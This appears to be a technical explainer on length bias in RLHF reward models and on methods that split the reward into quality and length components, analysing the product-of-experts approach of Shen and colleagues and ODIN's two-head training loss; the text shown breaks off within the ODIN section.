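# Reward models with separate length and quality components

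## Why reward models favour long answers, and what splitting the reward requires

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model. Long responses tend to get higher scores than short ones, and language models trained on those scores tend to become wordy. Since 2023, researchers have worked on one group of remedies that divides the score into a part for quality and a part for length, and trains the language model on the quality part only.

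### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, and an annotator marks the better one. We write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other.

The reward model r learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer y⁺ to

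P(y⁺ over y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

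The predicted preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x therefore changes no predicted preference, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, proves this and concludes that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measure.

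The second stage trains the language model, which in this setting has the name "policy" and the symbol π. The policy should earn high scores without drifting too far from the model it started as, π_ref. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) optimizes this objective by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

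The objective has an exact solution, from which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start their analysis of reward corrections. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). For two answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, training thus multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by

exp( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β ).

The constant c(x) cancels here too, so only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect the policy.

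### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Most studies of length bias report a Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation between score and length. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it also picks up curved relations that steadily rise or fall. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of points that have the same order by score as by length, minus the share that have opposite orders.

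The correlation between length and score depends more on which answers go into the calculation than on which of the three formulas one uses. Take two prompts with two answers each. Prompt A has answers of 100 and 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with scores of 1 and 2. Prompt B has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. Over the four answers together, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between length and score are all zero, yet on each prompt the longer answer scores one point higher.

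The covariance is zero because two effects cancel. Within each prompt, score rises with length, which contributes +25. Between prompts, score falls with length, because B's answers are on average longer (350 tokens against 150) and lower-scoring (1 against 1.5). This contributes −25. Training a policy on these scores would still make it wordier, because at β = 0.5 the formula above multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e², about 7.4, on both prompts.

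It is also easy to change the pooled figure without changing anything that affects the policy. Adding one point to both of B's scores makes the pooled Pearson correlation 0.8, while subtracting one point makes it about −0.5. The Bradley-Terry loss and the best policy are the same in all three cases.

This can happen in real data. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures a related correlation, between the length of a model's written reasoning and the probability of a correct answer after it. With 1,000 samples for each of 100 problems, the pooled correlation could be quite different from the average of the per-problem correlations. This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside every group vanishes or reverses once the groups are merged. Lamparth and colleagues note that harder prompts draw longer answers, which is a reason to expect the same of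 reward models. A pooled correlation mixes this variation between prompts with the variation within each prompt that training acts on.

Comparing scores across prompts matters when a reward model is used to select training data from a large pool of answers to many prompts, because the constant c(x) determines which prompts are selected. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change any best-of-N choice, but it made the selected data worse for all six reward models in its main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. The score differences between prompts contained information about quality, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain them.

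Neither kind of correlation measures the size of the effect. In the example, the within-prompt correlation is 1 on both prompts, and it would still be 1 if the longer answer scored only a hundredth of a point higher. The policy depends on the difference in reward divided by β.

### The evidence for length bias

The early evidence comes from small models that are now outdated. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies from Llama-7B on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as preferences) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). They sampled eight answers per prompt and calculated the Pearson correlation between score and length within each prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

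The preference data also favoured longer responses, though much less strongly. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. A difference of this size is enough for a reward model to lower its loss by favouring length. On Stack, a reward model that could detect only which of two responses is longer would minimise its loss by scoring the longer one 0.39 points higher, because σ(0.39) is 0.596. With the KL weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy for that reward would multiply the odds of the longer answer by more than ten thousand. PPO runs stop far short of this optimum, but a slight preference for length in the data can still produce a strong one in the policy.

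Reward models also relied on length more than the data warranted. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data and found that the score difference between the two responses stayed close to zero for most pairs. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response, and in the great majority of confident mistakes, people had preferred the shorter one. The network seems to have learned length, an easy feature, in place of harder ones.

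Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often did not reliably help. It reduced the correlation to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance. Results like these are much of the case for handling length in the reward model instead of in the data.

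Training also lengthened the policies' average answers, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the gain in score came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and counted only the improvement within bins. This was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on length and trained policies on that. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated annotators were language models that may favour long answers, so these win rates could overstate the quality of both policies.

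*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent reward models. It tested an older model based on DeBERTa and four newer ones at or near the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models pick the best response. The table combines three of the paper's measurements. The pooled Spearman correlations use the responses in RewardBench 2. The within-prompt Pearson correlations use 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval. The last two columns use school maths problems and show how often the reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and then with a wordy rewrite of it (477 words).

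| Reward model | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

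All five pooled correlations are positive, but this does not establish that every model still has some of the old bias, because the correlations do not control for content. If the better responses in a benchmark are also longer, an accurate reward model will show a positive correlation even without bias.

The maths test is closer to a fair comparison, since the short and long answers are both correct. DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards length, picking the correct answer about half the time when it is short and 84% of the time when it is padded. The four newer models lose between 7 and 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer gets longer. Fein and colleagues connect this with the curated training data, which the models' developers designed to remove the preference for verbosity, and which may have overcorrected. Because the longer versions add padding as well as words,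 some of the drop could be a reasonable dislike of padding, though that hardly justifies scoring a wrong answer higher. Current reward models still have a length bias, but we can no longer assume that it favours long answers.

The gap between pooled and within-prompt figures is large in practice too. On the same AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation across the five models was 0.316 when pooled and 0.103 within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. It reduced the pooled figure to 0.037 but slightly raised the within-prompt figure, to 0.116.

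Policies can still exploit the bias. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a run that trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that rates each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model's average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Under the paper's rescaled reward, the same model's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require longer answers.

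Answers don't always grow that much during training. When Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, with no length penalty, the average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. But they capped answers at 256 tokens and trained for 600 steps, which left little room for growth.

### What preference data cannot decide

The remedy at issue writes the reward as a sum,

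r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + r_L(x, y),

with a quality component r_Q that should track content and a length component r_L that should absorb the effect of length. Developers fit the sum to preference pairs and then train the policy on r_Q alone.

Preference pairs cannot determine r_Q and r_L separately. Adding any function h(x, y) of the prompt and response to r_Q and subtracting it from r_L leaves their sum unchanged for every response, so the predicted preferences and the loss are also unchanged. More data does not help, because both versions predict the same preference for every possible pair.

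Different splits of the same reward can predict the same preferences. Suppose the full reward is 1 for a short answer and 2 for a long answer to the same prompt. One split gives both answers an r_Q of 1 and assigns the extra point to r_L. Another assigns the whole reward to r_Q and sets r_L to zero. A third sets r_Q to 1 for the short answer and 0 for the long one, with r_L at 0 and 2. All three predict that people will choose the long answer 73% of the time. Training a policy on r_Q would not favour either length under the first split, but would favour longer answers under the second and shorter ones under the third. This ambiguity is worse than that of the constant c(x), which affects neither the loss nor the policy.

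Limiting r_L's input to the token count solves only half the problem, because the network behind r_Q still receives the entire response. That network can infer the length, so any function of length can move from r_L into r_Q without affecting the loss. A workable design must also constrain r_Q, or fix r_L by other means before r_Q can learn the effect of length.

Every design therefore uses information from outside the preferences. The two-head model roughly works by using a token count and requiring that r_Q not correlate with it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) adds a weaker model, a smaller "bias-only expert" trained alongside the main reward model, and relies on it to pick up the length effect. Fein and colleagues use labels, pairing a correct answer with a wordier version of itself and marking which is which.

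Any method of splitting the reward separates length from quality in a way that the preferences did not, and it may separate them wrongly because length is sometimes part of quality. A longer answer can cover more of the question, or include a needed warning or a step that a beginner would miss. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate, since length can correlate with informativeness. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as the standard example of a mixed feature. They argue that it contributes directly to the true reward through comprehensiveness, but is also associated with hedging and with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

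The length-only experiment from 2023 suggests that length and quality are hard to separate. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced answers averaging 141 tokens, which won 48% of the time against that model's ordinary answers. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. RLCD showed the same pattern, with win rates of 52% for the longest of eight and 64% for the trained policy, whose answers were again shorter. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the easiest way to write more was to be more descriptive. If so, rewarding length also led the policy to add some content.

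Assigning all the reward that correlates with length to the length component, r_L, and then discarding r_L also discards the reward for the content that longer answers add. How much of that reward is worth keeping probably varies by prompt, since some prompts call for long answers and others for a single line.

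## A product of experts: a small length-biased model trained beside the main one

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Wei Shen, Rui Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University use a second, smaller reward model as the length component. They train both models together on the same preference pairs, hoping that the small one will learn the preference for long answers and leave the main one to learn the rest. After training, they discard the small model and use only the main one to score the policy's answers. The 2023 experiments use models that are now long out of date. The idea behind the method is older and comes from work on a different problem.

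### Dividing the work by multiplying predictions

Shen and colleagues combine their two models as a product of experts. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed combining several probability models by multiplying the probabilities they give to each possible outcome d, then rescaling the results to sum to one:

p(d) = f₁(d) · f₂(d) · … / Σ_c f₁(c) · f₂(c) · …

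A product of experts can be sharper than its individual models, unlike the more familiar average of their probabilities, because any one expert can rule out an outcome by giving it a very low probability. Each expert can therefore cover one aspect of the data and stay vague about the others. In Hinton's example for sentences, one expert handles tense agreement and another handles number agreement between subject and verb.

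In 2019, three groups applied this division of labour to shortcuts in language-understanding datasets. They worked mainly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. People writing contradictions for the standard datasets often negated the premise, so a classifier can do well by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds a "not". In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone, which should make the task impossible. It was right on 61.8% of one test set, compared with 34.2% for always giving the most common answer.

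Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a "bias-only" model on the shortcut features and froze it. They then trained the main model so that the product of the two models' probabilities fitted the labels, and used the main model alone at test time. Because the bias-only model already accounted for the shortcut during training, learning it would do little to improve the main model's fit. Work by He and colleagues used the same two stages but described them as adding scores, with the main model fitting whatever the biased model left unexplained.

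Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the main model and the bias-only model at the same time. The bias-only model still had its own loss and received only the biased features. On a fact-checking test where the claim alone gives no clue to the answer, their product of experts raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%. Researchers still use the approach for language inference, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

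The mathematical case for the product depends on an assumption, which Clark and colleagues set out. Split an example x into its bias features, x_bias, and everything else, x_rest. Suppose that these two parts are independent of each other once we know the label c. Bayes' rule then gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_rest) · p(c | x_bias) / p(c).

If all labels are equally common, p(c) is constant and drops out. The bias-only model supplies p(c | x_bias), so the main model can complete the product with p(c | x_rest), the prediction made without the shortcut.

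For preference pairs, the label c records which of two responses people preferred, and x_bias is the difference in length. The assumption then requires the differences in length and content to be independent once we know which response won. This is hard to believe, since a winning answer that is much longer than its rival usually also covers more of the question.

Clark and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They added a token to the start of each hypothesis. In 80% of the training examples this token matched the correct label nine times out of ten, and in the other 20% it was random. A marker at the end of the hypothesis showed the main model, but not the bias-only model, which kind of example it was.

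On examples with a random token, the main model should have assigned a probability of about 33% to the class the token indicated, but it assigned 22.5% on average. It had learned to subtract the bias-only model's prediction wherever the marker showed that prediction to be unreliable. This corrected the combined prediction during training, but made the main model's own predictions wrong once the bias-only model was removed.

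A reward model could make the same mistake with length. A bias expert that favours long answers everywhere will be wrong on prompts that call for a short one. The main expert can lower the joint loss by penalising length on these prompts more than people's preferences justify, and the policy would then train on the excessive penalty. Clark and colleagues reduced the problem by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, which raised the 22.5% to 34.5%. Shen and colleagues use the plain product, without this weight.

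### The two experts and their combined score

The main expert is an instruction-tuned language model with about 7 billion parameters, such as LLaMA or BLOOMZ. The bias expert is a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ model straight from pretraining. Each has an added linear layer that turns its final features into a score.

Three differences are meant to make the bias expert, rather than the main expert, learn the effect of length. The bias expert is much smaller and has a higher learning rate. Shen and colleagues say this rate is typically three times the main expert's, but the settings they list are 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, a ratio of 1.6. They cite earlier research suggesting that small models with high learning rates pick up simple, coarse patterns. They also add Gaussian noise to the bias expert's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. The noise blurs the meaning of the text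 but leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

The paper prints the combined score as

r̂(x, y) = Softmax( log r_φ(x, y) + log r_ψ(x, y) ),

where r_φ is the main expert and r_ψ the bias expert. Both experts train on a single loss, −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ).

This formula cannot be correct as printed, because it takes the logarithm of a reward score, which can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Several of the average rewards that Shen and colleagues report are negative. The formula closely follows one from Clark and colleagues, but they took logarithms of probabilities, which are positive. Hinton notes that the factors in a product need not be probabilities, provided they are positive.

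The softmax causes a separate problem. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one, so if we apply it to the two responses in a pair, their values of r̂ differ by less than 1. The predicted probability that one is preferred to the other therefore stays below σ(1) ≈ 73%.

The formula makes sense if we treat each expert's score as a logarithm already. Write r_Q for the main expert's score and r_L for the bias expert's, and let m and b be the margins by which each one favours the preferred response:

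m = r_Q(x, y⁺) − r_Q(x, y⁻),  b = r_L(x, y⁺) − r_L(x, y⁻).

By itself, the main expert would give the observed preference a probability of σ(m), and the bias expert would give it σ(b). Multiplying these and rescaling yields

σ(m) σ(b) / ( σ(m) σ(b) + σ(−m) σ(−b) ) = σ(m + b),

because σ(z) / σ(−z) = e^z. So multiplying the two experts' probabilities is the same as adding their scores. The product of experts is the sum r = r_Q + r_L in another form, and its loss on a pair is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(m + b).

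### How the bias expert changes what the main expert learns

Gradient descent adjusts the main expert in proportion to the slope of this loss with respect to m:

−∂loss / ∂m = 1 − σ(m + b) = σ(−m − b).

We can read this as the pair's weight, or how strongly it pushes the main expert to raise its margin. When the main expert favors neither response (m = 0), the weight without a bias expert is 0.5. With one, the weight falls to σ(−2) = 0.12 if the bias expert is right by a margin of 2 and rises to σ(2) = 0.88 if it is wrong by 2. A pair that the bias expert gets wrong here counts more than seven times as much as one it gets right.

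*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) gives the same analysis for classification. The main model keeps receiving a gradient on examples that the weak model gets confidently wrong, even if the main model already classifies them correctly. The gradient fades early on examples that the weak model gets confidently right, and in the extreme case the main model learns nothing from them.

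This removes the main expert's length bias only if the bias expert's margins are the right size. On the Stack dataset, where the longer response won in 59.6% of pairs, the best margin for a bias expert that detects only which response is longer is the 0.39 points calculated earlier. This margin gives each longer-chosen pair a weight of 0.404 and each longer-rejected pair a weight of 0.596. Multiplying each group's share of the data by its weight gives a total pull of 0.596 × 0.404 towards long answers and 0.404 × 0.596 towards short ones. The two are equal, so training doesn't push the main expert to favour either length. Without a bias expert, every pair would start with a weight of 0.5, and the larger number of longer-chosen pairs would produce a net pull towards long answers.

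A bias expert with a margin of 2 on every pair would be overconfident here. Pairs in which the longer response was rejected make up 40% of the data but would supply 83% of the total weight. The main expert would then learn mostly from the bias expert's mistakes and overcorrect, learning to penalise length. The aim is to balance these pairs with those in which the longer response was chosen.

The balance also assumes that the bias expert learns the effect of length before the main expert does. Clark and He ensured this by training the bias model first and freezing it, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it a separate loss. In Shen and colleagues' design, both experts learn only from the joint loss, which has the same slope with respect to b and m. Since the loss gives neither expert an advantage in learning the effect of length, whether the bias expert learns it first depends on its size,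 learning rate and noisy input.

In a simplified case, suppose each expert has only one parameter, a coefficient on length that starts at zero. Under plain gradient descent, both experts receive the same gradient at every step, so they divide the length effect in proportion to their learning rates. With the listed rates of 8 millionths for the bias expert and 5 millionths for the main expert, the bias expert would learn 62% of the effect and the main expert 38%. Even with a ratio of three to one, the main expert would learn a quarter. Real networks differ from this example in too many ways for these figures to be predictions, but the example gives a reason to expect that joint training will remove only part of the bias.

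### Length correlations and trained policies

Shen and colleagues report the correlation between score and length on the evaluation set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compare an ordinary reward model with the main expert for three base models, including Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions.

| Base model | Spearman, ordinary | Spearman, main expert | Pearson, ordinary | Pearson, main expert |
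|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.387 | 0.235 | 0.393 | 0.299 |
| LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.242 | 0.277 | 0.221 |
| Alpaca | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.177 | 0.149 |

All six correlations fall by between 8% and 39% but remain positive. They are pooled across prompts rather than calculated within each prompt. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias to some extent but may not eliminate it.

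The effect on the trained policies is easier to interpret. The next table gives each policy's average answer length before PPO, after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and after PPO with the main expert. Rm-static is the second preference dataset in the study.

| Policy and prompts | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with main expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, HH-RLHF | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA, HH-RLHF | 468 | 503 | 485 |
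| Alpaca, HH-RLHF | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| BLOOMZ, rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 |
| LLaMA, rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 |
| Alpaca, rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 |

Training with the main expert produced shorter answers than training with the ordinary reward model in all six comparisons. For Alpaca, it prevented 59% of the growth in length on HH-RLHF and 55% on rm-static. In the training curves, answers keep getting longer under the ordinary reward model but level off after a slight increase under the main expert. The unit of length is unclear. Training capped answers at 512 tokens, so an average of 689 suggests that length was measured in characters or that evaluation used a looser cap.

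The two tables differ on which model has the worst length bias. With an ordinary reward model, the correlation between length and reward is highest for BLOOMZ, at about 0.39, yet ordinary PPO made its answers only 2% longer on HH-RLHF. Alpaca has the lowest correlation, about 0.18, but its answers grew by 34%. The policies may differ in how readily they write longer answers, and a pooled correlation is a poor predictor of what training will do.

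Shen and colleagues also compared answers from the trained Alpaca policies on HH-RLHF, counting a tie as half a win. The policy trained with the main expert had a win rate against ordinary PPO of 57.5% according to human annotators, 59.6% according to GPT-4 and 61.4% according to AlpacaFarm, a system of simulated annotators. Its answers were shorter, so any preference for length among the judges would have lowered its win rate. This makes the result more convincing than a similar win rate for a wordier policy, though the human evaluation used only a limited number of samples.

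However, ordinary PPO may have been a weak baseline. Against the starting policy, which had no reinforcement learning, the new policy's win rate was only 54.2% with human annotators and 56.4% with GPT-4. This is lower than its win rate against ordinary PPO, so ordinary PPO probably made the answers slightly worse.

Average rewards from other models are less favourable. A reward model built on GPT-J, an older open language model, scored the new policy's answers slightly below those of ordinary PPO in all six comparisons. For Alpaca, the scores were 0.221 against 0.241 on HH-RLHF and 0.289 against 0.291 on rm-static. The GPT-J model may have its own length bias, which would explain a small deficit for shorter answers. Shen and colleagues tested only two datasets and leave open how far the findings extend to larger ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic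 Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) later included the method in a PPO comparison with newer models, where it had little effect on average benchmark accuracy.

In the ablation, which tests parts of the design separately, the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences changes little. With BLOOMZ as the base, the ordinary reward model was right on 66.94% of HH-RLHF test pairs, and the two other versions on 67.11% and 67.53%. The table labels these versions as "without" the product of experts and "without" the input noise, but both labels probably should read "with". As printed, they would mean that removing parts of the method improves it, whereas according to the text both parts raise accuracy. The row labeled as lacking the product of experts also includes an accuracy for the bias expert.

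On that reading, the product of experts adds 0.17 percentage points and the noise another 0.42. These gains are small, since even with 10,000 test pairs the standard error of one such accuracy would be about half a point. The method did not noticeably reduce accuracy, unlike the balanced datasets that Singhal and colleagues tried. But accuracy can't show whether the split worked. If the test pairs favour longer responses, as the training pairs do, a reward model that loses some length bias could lose accuracy even while its judgement of content improves.

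### Whether the bias expert learns length

The design works as described only if the bias expert learns length and little else, but the bias expert never receives length as an explicit input or label. Its input is the full prompt and response with noise added to the embeddings, and it trains on the same preference labels as the main expert. Shen and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method needs no prior information about length, but it also means we have to infer from indirect evidence what the bias expert has learned.

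Some of the evidence shows that the bias expert rewards something that makes answers longer without making them better, as measured by an outside GPT-J reward model. When an Alpaca policy was trained on the bias expert's score alone, its answers grew to an average length of 684 on HH-RLHF and 713 on rm-static, almost as long as under ordinary PPO. The GPT-J model scored these answers at 0.148 and 0.152, below the 0.191 and 0.193 it gave the policy before PPO.

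Earlier work also found that small models tend to learn shortcuts without anyone specifying them. Sanh and colleagues trained a language-inference model with only 4 million parameters on complete examples. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for a model with 110 million parameters. They examined 1,000 training examples that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 86% of them, it had followed one of two known shortcuts, answering "contradiction" because of a negation word or "entailment" because the two sentences shared many words.

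The bias expert's accuracy suggests that it has learned something about content as well as length. In the ablation, it was right on 66.6% of test pairs, compared with 67.5% for the main expert. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, always choosing the longer response would have been right between 55.7% and 63.1% of the time. HH-RLHF may differ from those datasets, but 66.6% would be high for a model that used only length.

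Another set of results, on model size, complicates this. With BLOOMZ models of four sizes, the accuracies were:

| Model size | Bias expert | Main expert |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

Only the largest size matches the ablation, so the bias expert there may have had 7.1 billion parameters instead of the 560 million in the described design. A bias expert with 56.4% accuracy could be using only length. But accuracy rises by ten points as the model grows, and telling which of two responses is longer should not be that much harder for a small model. The larger bias experts probably get their extra accuracy from the content of the responses.

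The two experts could have learned different things despite their similar accuracy, because they could be right on different pairs. A more direct test would use pairs of responses of equal length, where a bias expert that had learned only length would do no better than chance. Another would check how well the difference in length predicts the bias expert's margin b. Shen and colleagues instead attribute the bias expert's behaviour to length after comparing its scores for preferred and rejected responses, a comparison that does not involve length.

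The rewards in the paper's main results also suggest that the two experts may not have fully separated length from quality. On rm-static, the LLaMA main expert gave an average score of 3.43 to answers from the Alpaca policy trained with the new method, but 3.85 to answers from the policy trained on the bias expert alone. The BLOOMZ main expert also scored the bias-trained policy higher on this dataset, by 1.23 to 0.97. On HH-RLHF, the LLaMA main expert again scored the bias-trained policy higher, but the BLOOMZ main expert scored it lower. If the bias expert had learned only length and the main expert only quality, training on the bias expert should not have produced answers that the main expert scored so highly. Either the main expert still rewards length, or the bias expert also rewards some of the same aspects of quality as the main expert.

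Length bias that remains in the main expert still makes the policy wordy, as the partial growth in Alpaca's answers suggests, and content that moves into the bias expert is lost from the reward. Sanh and colleagues saw an extreme case of the second problem when they enlarged the weak model from 4 million to 41 million parameters. It then predicted most examples correctly and with confidence, so the main model trained mainly on the exceptions. The main model's accuracy was 97% on test pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment, but 3% on pairs where it rightly does. On the ordinary test set it was 28%, which is worse than guessing among the three answers.

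A bias expert needs to be strong enough to capture length but too weak to capture quality, and model size and noise control this only loosely. He et al. warned that even a deliberately limited input can contain useful information, so a biased classifier's success is not entirely due to bias. The full text of a response contains far more useful information than its token count, which is the length information that ODIN, a reward model with two heads, uses in training.

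## The two-head reward model: how ODIN is trained

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the token count directly into the training loss, whereas Shen and colleagues' bias expert never receives the length of a response. ODIN's reward model is one network with two output heads, one for quality and one for length. The loss falls when the length head's output correlates with the token count and rises when the quality head's output correlates with it. Once the reward model is trained, ODIN discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

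The ODIN paper came out in February 2024 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. Its experiments use Vicuna-7B, a chat model now long out of date, but later reward models use similar correlation losses.

### Two heads on one network

An ordinary reward model turns the prompt and response into a vector of features, h(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in Vicuna-7B. A linear head then computes the score as a weighted sum of those entries. ODIN has two sets of weights instead of one:

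r_Q(x, y) = W_Q · h(x, y),  r_L(x, y) = W_L · h(x, y).

ODIN's extra head adds about 4,000 parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Shen and colleagues trained a second network. Li and colleagues describe Shen and colleagues' method as an extra head that predicts length, but that description fits ODIN better.

Both heads learn from preference pairs through a ranking loss on their sum:

ranking loss = −log σ( r_Q(x, y⁺) + r_L(x, y⁺) − r_Q(x, y⁻) − r_L(x, y⁻) ).

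If m and b are again the margins by which r_Q and r_L favour the preferred response, this loss is −log σ(m + b), which is the product-of-experts loss. ODIN is therefore also a product of two experts, and the pair weights derived for that design apply here.

One head can represent every total reward that two heads can, because the sum of the two heads, (W_Q + W_L) · h(x, y), is also a single weighted sum of the features. Chen and colleagues suggest, however, that two heads should have better capacity than one.

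The ranking loss gives both heads the same gradient, as it does with Shen and colleagues' two experts. If the heads also had the same learning rate, each would learn half of the reward, including half of the length bias, apart from differences due to their random starting values. Training a policy on half the reward is the same as training it on the full reward with β doubled, so discarding one head would weaken the length bias only as much as it weakened the rest of the reward.

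Something else has to distinguish the heads. Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that unsupervised learning can't separate the factors behind a dataset without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Chen's group therefore supervises every component except one. Length has an exact label, the token count, so they supervise length and treat quality as whatever remains.

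### The length loss

The length loss uses the Pearson correlation between each head's scores and the number of tokens, len(y):

length loss = |corr(r_Q, len)| − corr(r_L, len).

The length loss ranges from −1 to 2, and it is lowest when r_Q has no correlation with length and r_L has a correlation of exactly 1. The loss uses the absolute value of r_Q's correlation because a quality head with a negative correlation would reward short answers. It uses r_L's correlation without an absolute value, so training pushes the length head's score to rise with length.

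Both correlation terms are necessary. Without |corr(r_Q, len)|, the quality head could keep as much of the length effect as before, even if the length head tracked length perfectly. The corr(r_L, len) term ties the length head to length. Otherwise, that head could absorb any part of the reward, including judgements of content, which would be lost when the head is discarded.

At the minimum of −1, the two heads are also uncorrelated with each other. A correlation of 1 between r_L and token count means that r_L is a linear function of token count within the batch, so anything uncorrelated with token count is also uncorrelated with r_L. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that the heads have not adapted to each other to reduce the ranking loss.

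This guarantee weakens quickly away from the minimum. If r_L has a correlation of 0.9 with length, 19% of its variance (1 − 0.9²) is not a linear effect of length and could reflect content. The correlation between r_L and r_Q could then be as high as 0.44, even if r_Q has no correlation with length.

A perfect length head also has to be a linear function of length, but people's preferences may not be linear. If they prefer longer responses up to a point and then stop caring about length, r_Q has to learn the curved part of that preference, or it remains unlearned. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes one of the later designs that use a non-linear curve instead.

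The length loss is based on a correlation across the answers in a batch, so small batches make it noisy. Chen and colleagues trained with batches of 128 pairs on eight GPUs, which is 16 pairs per GPU if they split the batch evenly. A head unrelated to length would still have an average absolute correlation of about 0.2 by chance with 16 answers, and about 0.07 with 128.

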